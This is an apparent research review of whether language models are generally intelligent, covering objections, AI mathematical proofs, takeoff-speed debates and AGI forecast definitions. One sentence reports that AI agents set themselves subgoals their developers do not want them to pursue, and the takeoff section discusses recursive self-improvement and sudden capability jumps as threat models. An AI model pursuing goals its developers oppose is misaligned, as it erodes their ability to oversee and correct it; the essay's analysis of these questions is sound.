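In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers already have a sufficient explanation of a model's behaviour, because they built it to predict tokens. He would call a machine intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it did. No program could pass this test, since its code and data always account for its output. We can also know that a network learned to predict text without knowing what it learned in order to do so, just as we can know that natural selection favours reproduction without knowing how people do algebra.

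A more serious objection is that developers design models to do well on the tests used to judge them, which Salvaggio (2026) calls circular in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. This is a good reason to give the Turing test little weight, because a program trained on human writing will naturally sound human. The objection matters less for tasks where sounding right is not enough, such as writing computer code, which Salvaggio notes either runs or doesn't.

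### Five objections about what models lack

A model's internal settings normally stay fixed once training ends. It can learn from what it reads during a task, but it loses what it learned when the task ends unless it or someone else keeps notes. Henry Molaison was in a similar position after brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form most new lasting memories. He later scored 112 on an IQ test, and few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, but he could not have learned a new profession. Notes help a model more than they helped him, because it can read thousands of pages in moments, but they preserve facts much better than skills. Since general intelligence is the ability to learn, this objection concerns generality itself. It is also the most serious of the five, because so much human ability builds up over months or years of practice.

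Models also need far more data than people do. When Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of driving data but no car that can drive itself everywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reader's answer that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours. A billion hours of driving data is 50 million times the 20 hours spent learning to drive, and still 10,000 times the teenager's total waking experience.

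Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year. They do play equally well, but a slow learner may never reach a good level where there are few examples to learn from, as with a rare disease or a new kind of business, so inefficient learning also limits generality. How much it limits generality depends on the stage of learning. The initial training of a language model takes vastly more text than a child hears, but the trained model may then pick up a new task from a handful of examples. Astra needed only one attempt to learn most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

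The objection that language models lack initiative mainly concerns their autonomy. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models have no persistent goals and rely on people to set their tasks and correct their work. Chen and colleagues respond that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never spoke first. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when it meets a new situation.

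They may have different goals in mind. Someone whose employer asks her to organise a conference has to set herself dozens of smaller goals. A machine that could not do this would be less general because it could not plan, but it would not need to want to organise conferences to be general. AI agents in 2026 set themselves many such smaller goals, including some their developers don't want them to pursue.

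Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who did much of his physics when he could hardly move. Hawking shows that someone can be intelligent without being able to move much, but he had moved normally for two decades before he fell ill. A better question is whether a model could learn to control a body if it had one. LeCun says that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. If models cannot learn such skills, their abilities are less general than a person's, though this limit does not matter under definitions of general intelligence that cover only mental tasks.

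Language models also make errors that no person would make, such as inventing a court case and giving a reference for it. Chen and colleagues note that people also have false memories and state them confidently. But a professor of philosophy usually has some idea which parts of the subject she knows badly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The people and the models often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

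This is mostly a problem of level, but it gets worse in long tasks. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. If it flagged the doubtful steps, someone could check only those.

### What a scientific result can show

Science is the hardest test of these claims, because scientists work on questions that nobody can yet answer. But a scientific result does not prove that the system behind it is general. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it cannot do anything else. Biologists had already chosen the problem and spent half a century working out the structures from which AlphaFold learned. Judging what a discovery shows about generality therefore requires knowing which parts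 of the work the system did and what else it can do.

General models now produce results too, most clearly in mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Epoch AI tried GPT-6 Astra on 68 that no one had yet solved. Astra solved two of them, or 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. That rate is low, but few mathematicians could expect to solve two in a career. The run is better evidence than a single announced success because it includes the failures.

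Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems on two grounds. Some of the problems were still open because few people had tried them, and the mathematician Terence Tao had observed that the models mainly searched through known techniques and recombined them very quickly. The first point is a good reason not to assume that every open problem is hard. The second is less damaging, because mathematicians also spend much of their time combining known techniques. Both are weaker objections to the results that followed.

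### Two prize problems

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to prove either that a smooth flow always stays smooth or that it can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's result was for a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force, which the institute's official statement of the problem allows in a proof of breakdown.

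Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results on the same day. Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that OpenAI's claim led to a controversy over credit. The AGI Society reported that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only formalised and verified it. The proof therefore gave little evidence about whether Brockman was right about Astra. In late November, Eisenstadt and Metz still wrote in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that AI "may" have solved the problem.

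In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even when a proof passes the check, a person must confirm that it proves the intended statement, because Lean confirms only that the argument establishes the statement as written. If someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes mistakenly wrote "every even number between 2 and 100", Lean would accept a correct proof of this much easier statement.

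On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns how closely a standard formula estimates the number of primes below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of that number.

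Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace the technique. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument. He published only the Lean code, because the written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

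Early checks have supported the proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release. However, the Clay Institute considers a prize only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

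If the proof stands, it will be very hard to argue that language models can only repeat their training data, since nobody had written a proof for Claude to repeat. Claude and Alpöge together would also have reached the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues thought unnecessary. But the proof is evidence of extraordinary ability in one subject, and mathematics suits these models unusually well because a computer can check the answers and there are no experiments to wait for. The other things Claude can do, such as translating a letter or planning a holiday, are better evidence of its generality.

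### Outside mathematics

The evidence from other sciences is weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings included the important ideas, Claude may have contributed little beyond organizing them. The best evidence would be a record of what the group told Claude and when.

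Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the research process. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further trial on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

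Two papers are a very small sample, the authors may have preferred their own approach to the questions, and newer models might do better. Still, the result fits the difference between mathematics and most research. An engineer can run a program to see whether it works, but no program can confirm that an experiment answers an interesting question or that the researcher has interpreted its result correctly.

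### Rediscovering relativity

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether a machine can come up with a truly new idea. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before a certain date, then see whether it could make a later discovery. His example is a model with a 1911 cut-off that must discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The main ideas and evidence were available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The model would have to work out how these were connected.

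The test would be difficult to run fairly. The training text could accidentally include the answer, for example in a reprint with a modern introduction or a book with the wrong date in a library catalogue. Researchers who know the answer might also give it away. If they asked whether gravity could be a curvature of space and time, they would be giving the model the theory's main idea. If they read 10,000 attempts and picked the one that looked most like Einstein's theory, they would be relying on their own judgement, when the test should measure the model's.

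Researchers have built small models with historical cut-offs. In late 2025, a group including economists at the University of Zurich described one family of them, Ranke-4B, which includes a version trained only on text written before 1913. The group designed it for studying how people of the time wrote and thought, not for making discoveries, and trained it on about 80 billion tokens, roughly a quarter as many as GPT-3. If a model this small failed to discover general relativity, we would learn very little, because a model of the same size trained on modern text would also be poor at physics.

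Hassabis's test also sets a much higher standard than Chen and colleagues do. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed it, though they all had general intelligence. Failing it would therefore be no evidence that a model lacked generality, but a model that passed would have shown that it could invent a new theory as well as solve problems people had already posed. Researchers could learn more about generality by testing a current model on many smaller discoveries, made in many fields shortly after its training data ended. The share it reproduced in each field would show whether its ability in mathematics extended to chemistry or history.

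## Whether generality arrives suddenly

Humanlike general intelligence is known to have appeared only once, in human evolution, so forecasters often treat that as a precedent for AI. Those who think a small change turned apes into people think the best AI system could go from mediocre to far better than people within months or even days. Those who attribute human generality to culture or to many separate abilities expect slower gains and more warning.

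Sudden progress here means a discontinuity, a jump well above the trend, and not just fast progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote the best-known case for gradual progress in 2018. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has known.

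### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI could cross the same kind of threshold that human ancestors did. Humans and chimpanzees differ only modestly in their biology, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress towards it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated what this implies. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained many abilities at once, some compact change must add them all. He said that among possible designs for minds, there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side", meaning that a small change in design produces a large gain in ability.

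Thane Ruthenis makes the stronger claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that generality is all-or-nothing. He argues that a mind either can form and use new concepts in any field or it cannot, and he compares this to universality in computers. A device that falls just short of universality can run only some programs, and one more feature lets it run all of them.

Ruthenis thinks the language models of 2023 did everything by filling in blanks in a huge stock of learned procedures, which they could not add to by themselves. For example, a model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked to add 3 answers 2, although it has presumably never seen that name before. He thinks it has learned a procedure with a blank for the variable's name. He also allows that a general ability could start out weak. People with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands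 of years before they built cities, so a machine's achievements might also lag behind the change that made them possible.

One of the first comments on his essay points out that the threshold for universal computing is very low. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each of which turns black or white according to its own colour and its two neighbours' colours, yet it can run any program if the row is long enough. If generality is similar, the simple neural networks of the 1990s may already have had it, and all progress since may have been in speed, memory and knowledge. AI could then have already passed the threshold, so its existence wouldn't imply a future jump.

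The same commenter asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if there were no threshold. He answered that animals would have more varied minds, and that people would often watch an octopus succeed at something and be unable to work out how. Not seeing these things is weak evidence for a threshold, because people would still understand octopuses much better than octopuses understand people if minds differed only in degree and humans were furthest along.

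### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replied in 2018 that natural selection had not favored the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on whether it can do science or build on what earlier generations knew. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could have gone unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to aid reproduction, they improved quickly. Similarly, a breeder who selected dogs for their coats for centuries and then began selecting them for speed would soon have much faster dogs, without discovering anything important about how dogs run.

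AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If generality is very useful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get some of it early. The first general systems should therefore be weak, and later ones should improve on them gradually.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that evolution can take only small steps. If small steps led to a rapid rise in ability, some small changes to a mind must have large effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. Developers who look for the steepest improvements would be more likely to find such changes. A commenter answered that if selection for intelligence began only late, the rise may have been steady from then on and may look abrupt only when compared with the whole history of life.

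The fossil record partly supports the commenter. Human ancestors' brains grew over more than two million years, while most technology appeared in the last ten thousand, when the brain changed little. But a comment on *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* points out that achievements are an imperfect guide to what a mind could learn. A jump in the ability to learn could therefore have happened long before anyone built anything impressive.

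### Could developers make the same oversight?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply and thought it depended on two claims. The first, to which he gave a 50% chance, is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second, to which he gave 30%, is that AI developers will continually pursue all the simple changes that would make their systems much more powerful.

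Ngo considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He estimated a 45% chance that the main reason is that natural selection did not favour these skills directly, because their benefits go largely to others. This explanation fits Christiano's view. Ngo gave a 40% chance that the skills are of little use to a species until its other abilities are nearly human, and a 15% chance that they are too complex for a species to acquire before then. In either of the last two cases, ability might rise abruptly even if somebody were selecting for it from the start.

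Copying shows how usefulness could rise this way. If each generation copies a technique correctly with probability *p*, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

1 / (1 − *p*)

This is 10 when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A small improvement in copying can therefore make techniques last much longer, which gives people more time to improve them. But the curve has no break, and some techniques are easier to copy than others. A species that was slowly getting better at copying would start to accumulate the easy ones well before the hard ones, so the change would be more gradual than the formula suggests.

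Ngo was less sure of his second claim because researchers have overlooked large improvements before. Many lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple networks. The effect of finding an improvement late depends on how ideas combine with computing power. Suppose a new idea doubles whatever a system can do. If developers find it after more computing power has made their systems 100 times as capable, the jump is 100 times as large as it would have been at the start. If the idea only replaces some computing power, it matters less as computing power grows, and progress is smoother.

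Developers also cannot select for usefulness directly. They train systems on whatever they can measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks. GPT-3, for example, learned to translate and add as a by-product of predicting text. Christiano could answer that developers still compare the finished models by usefulness and keep the better ones. Ngo concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but far from fully convincing. He moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because many other considerations affect the question.

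### Small causes with large effects

Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that generality might develop differently when developers aim for it. But he objected that Christiano had given a reason to set the human case aside without showing that progress would be smooth. He argued that an invention with 95% of the necessary ideas might not have even 10% of the effect. As an example, he asked where to find a company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

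A nuclear reactor illustrates his point. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, some of which split more atoms. If 1,000 neutrons lead on average to 999 in the next round, the reaction dies out. If they lead to 1,001, it grows, and after 10,000 rounds there are about 22 million. AI research might behave like this once AI systems do it themselves. If each improvement leads on average to *r* further improvements by AI, then one improvement by people leads to this many in total, including itself:

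1 / (1 − *r*)

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something else runs out. This calculation partly supports both men. Crossing the threshold does make a drastic difference, but if *r* rises slowly, AI will speed up research tenfold and then a hundredfold first, which people would notice. They would miss this warning only if one advance took *r* from, say, 0.5 to 1.1.

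Christiano expected such warnings. He argued that before any system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one would have done so in a month. He attributed AlphaGo's leap in playing strength to a large laboratory entering a field that had mostly consisted of lone programmers. He did not expect a similar leap with general AI, because by then companies would be investing enormous sums and would already have made the easy improvements.

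The two men tried to find bets about the following years and mostly failed. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from having much effect on economic output before the end of the world, so, like Christiano, he did not predict sudden fortunes. Christiano complained that a view compatible with nearly any near-term outcome should not get credit when events are surprising. This is fair, but the same compatibility means that ordinary near-term outcomes do little to refute the view. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

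### Pope's bottleneck

In 2022 Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly start to work across many fields. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued the next year that human evolution is no evidence for such a moment. In most species, an animal passes on its genes but almost nothing it has learned. Cumulative culture let humans pass on what they learned and build on it over generations.

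Pope roughly estimates how much difference this could make. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while natural selection acts once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would move over 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This figure treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But the argument would hold even if the figure were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

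Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing power on training large models, rather than on training millions of small ones and discarding what each has learned, so they can't get a billionfold increase in learning by eliminating such waste. On this account, people became capable in so many fields because they gathered knowledge about those fields, not because of a small change to the brain, so an AI system shouldn't become much more general without new data either.

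He thought a fast takeoff was still possible by other routes. AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out their own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than people do. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance.

Later writers have questioned whether AI is free of the bottleneck. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2025 that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. But he stressed that people built up science and technology without any outside training data, and that an AI system able to learn in this open-ended way could go far beyond what its developers had taught it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also argued that year that millions of copies of one model could do different jobs at once, and that if the model could keep and combine what they all learned, its value might jump.

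These are good objections to the claim that no such bottleneck exists. A model without notes still loses what it learned when a task ends, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it. But developers already preserve some of this knowledge by saving notes and by training new models on records of earlier work. If they improve these methods a little at a time, the bottleneck will widen gradually. A sudden jump would require a method to go from nearly useless to very good in one step.

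### Hanson's many tools

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thought that a mind's power comes from many separate tools and a great deal of detailed knowledge about particular things. In a later post he compared "intelligence" to "betterness". Cars, schools and medicines can all get better, but nobody expects a theory of betterness that improves them all at once. He suspected that "intelligence" was also a name for many different strengths.

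If Hanson is right, AI should improve one ability at a time, with each advance adding a little to the whole. Progress should also be spread across many projects, because a company with a better planning tool could sell it, rivals could copy it, and a single project would find it hard to make everything it needed. Yudkowsky thought a single project might get far ahead because the design of a mind mattered more than its content, which a well-designed mind could gather quickly.

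Hanson estimated that farming and then industry each made the economy grow many times faster, and he thought another such change could make it double in a matter of weeks. He expected computer copies of human brains to cause this change. That cause looks much less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying.

Language models are some evidence for each man's view. A fairly simple design learned law, poetry and programming together, without separate tools, as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But it needed a large part of all human writing to do so, which suggests that Hanson was right about content. His prediction that progress would be widely spread has also held up well so far. For example, three rival companies reached nearly perfect scores on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games within a few months of one another.

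### What each view predicts

| View | Broad measures of ability | Warning before machines far surpass people |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold (Yudkowsky, Soares, Ruthenis) | Almost any trend, then a jump in nearly everything | Little or none |
| Constant selection for usefulness (Christiano) | Steady gains that speed up as AI helps with research | Several years of large economic effects |
| No hidden bottleneck (Pope) | Gains in line with computing power and data | Depends on how quickly AI takes over research |
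| Many tools and much content (Hanson) | Steady gains, one ability after another | Long, with many companies close together |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is one of the broadest measures available. The top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI calculated that the top score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The rise of 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is close to the newer rate.

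The change of pace in 2024 is some evidence that progress does not always follow one steady line. That year, OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, so a new method may have caused the change. But there was no sudden jump. At the current rate, a jump equal to five years' progress would put one model 75 points above its predecessor, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to Astra was only 41 points.

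METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by task length. It times skilled people on each task and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced the recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) used a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time, and put the doubling time at a little over four months.

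Growth in the time horizon also sped up without an obvious jump, but METR can no longer measure the horizon reliably. In the spring of 2026, it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 54 hours by October, which METR's tasks could not reliably distinguish from 500 hours. A jump since the spring could therefore have gone undetected.

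### Sudden rises on single tests

Scores on particular benchmarks have often risen abruptly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between. These rises can happen even if underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem depends on its ability *C* and the problem's difficulty *D* like this:

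chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × (*C* − *D*)))

GPT-5 is at 150 on the index and Astra is at 167. On a test made up entirely of problems with a difficulty of 160, GPT-5 would score about 2% and Astra about 94%. Scores on a test whose problems are all similarly hard will therefore barely rise for years and then make nearly all their gains in about one year, even if ability does not jump.

Some apparent leaps also follow earlier results that drew less attention. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This surprised mainly people who had not followed the earlier results. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that in May a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad, and that older models seemed close to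 doing so.

Income from programming assistants is harder to reconcile with Christiano's version of gradual progress. In 2021 he guessed that OpenAI's assistant, Codex, might start by earning less than $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2021 would have brought it to about $160 million in 2025. Late that year, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. The technology had improved through many versions, as Christiano expected, but income from it grew much faster than he had guessed.

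### How much the record can settle

Smooth progress so far is stronger evidence against an early jump than against a threshold at an unknown date. Suppose that in early 2023 a person thought a threshold was 50% likely to exist, and that if it did, developers had a 10% chance of crossing it each year. After three and a half years without a jump, her belief in the threshold should fall from 50% to about 41%. If she had instead put the yearly chance at 50%, her belief should fall to about 8%. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised if ten years passed with much useful AI but no AGI, so his position is closer to the 10% case.

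A straight line on Epoch's index also doesn't rule out an important change inside the models. The index covers only models that outsiders have tested, and its benchmarks mostly measure short tasks. If a model became able to learn for months on end, one-hour tests might barely reflect the change at first. Ruthenis expects something like this when he says a general ability could start out weak.

Research by AI systems offers a better test, because both sides think it matters. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Christiano's account will look right if AI's share of the work keeps growing and research speeds up in proportion. Yudkowsky's will look right if the share approaches 100% and the pace of progress hardly changes until one system suddenly moves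 years ahead.

Developers could look for a threshold more directly by testing the copies of a model that they save during training. They would measure how quickly each copy learns unfamiliar tasks in several unrelated fields, including tasks that take weeks. A jump in all the fields between two consecutive copies, with no change in the training data, would be strong evidence for a threshold. A gradual rise in every field up to and beyond human performance would be strong evidence against a threshold within the human range. Ruthenis says that inventing a new field of science would be definitive proof of general intelligence. If a model can do that, and its predecessors could do nearly as much, the all-or-nothing view will be very hard to defend.

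## How the definition changes the forecast date

Published dates for AGI range from "already here" to the second half of this century. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about the pace of progress, and the rest comes from forecasters putting dates on different events.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. In late October 2026 the median dates were 3 September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and 8 November 2030 for a "general" one. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. Its latest results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A much smaller survey by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai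 mare risc al AI*, reached 103 researchers in October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel from April and May.

The table also includes forecasts from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and co-founded DeepMind, and from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes scenarios of AI development.

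| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents | Already here | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | September 2027 | One system passes a Turing test, a test of common sense in language and a school mathematics exam, and learns an Atari game |
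| Shane Legg, "minimal AGI" | 50% chance by 2028 | A machine can do the mental tasks that people can typically do |
| AI Futures Project, "automated coder" | About 2028 to 2030 | AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company |
| Metaculus, "general" | November 2030 | One system passes a harder Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exam questions and programming problems |
| AI Impacts survey | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
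| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 2050, assuming it happens before 2100 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost |

The 2050 date is a median that assumes most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the year is around 2057.

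A footnote in the same post words the definition differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but it sets no limit on cost and does not require success in every occupation.

### The small print on Metaculus

The "weakly general" question originally had a bolder title. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* set four conditions for a single system:

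- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people in conversation;
- score at least 90% on Winograd questions, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
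- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had reportedly met every condition except the game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the exam, and the Metaculus question requires one system to do everything. Many SAT papers are also on the internet, so outsiders can't easily check how many a model has trained on. The Loebner Prize has caused trouble too, and Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "Ambiguous".

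*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. MuZero scored zero on it. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games well enough that it may now be able to learn this one, but the question stays open until someone demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions or its developers credibly claim that it does. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that the median was once 18 October 2025, and a trader on that site bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

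The "general" question has quite different conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions to try to identify it as a machine, and may send it images and audio. Given suitable robot arms, it must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems. A language model that could do every office job very well would still fail if it could not control the arms.

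### The same forecasters, asked about different events

Comparing the two Metaculus questions gives a rough estimate of how much the definition changes the forecast date, because they share a platform and probably many forecasters.

| Date of the forecasts | "Weakly general" | "General" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 years |
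| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the "weakly general" date moved ten months later while the "general" date moved earlier. If both medians depended only on beliefs about AI progress, we would expect them to move in the same direction. Forecasters may have started to doubt that anyone would soon run the easier tests. The October 2025 figure comes from Anthony's question, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

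The robotics requirement probably accounts for much of the gap. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) includes a Turing test much like the one in the "general" question but doesn't require a robot to assemble a model car. Its median in October 2025 was May 2029, about four years before the "general" date at the time. The comparison is rough because only 175 people had answered this question, against more than 1,700 for the others.

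The date is uncertain by more under a single definition than it differs between definitions. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecasts for "general" AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Someone who learned exactly which definition a forecaster had in mind would still be left with most of that eight-year range.

AI Impacts' surveys show a much larger gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023. In the published version, their combined forecast gives a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines will outperform humans at every possible task. It reaches a 50% chance that all occupations will be fully automatable only in 2116, 69 years later.

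These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, including the work of coordinating its tasks. So if the answer about tasks is right, full automation of occupations should be possible by 2047. It could come earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, nevertheless suggests that the question about occupations includes economic deployment as well as capability. A likelier explanation for the different answers is that the wording brought different things to mind. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones,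 such as surgeon and truck driver, and another that they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing a difficult job may bring more obstacles to mind than reading the abstract phrase "every task". Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none had to reconcile conflicting answers.

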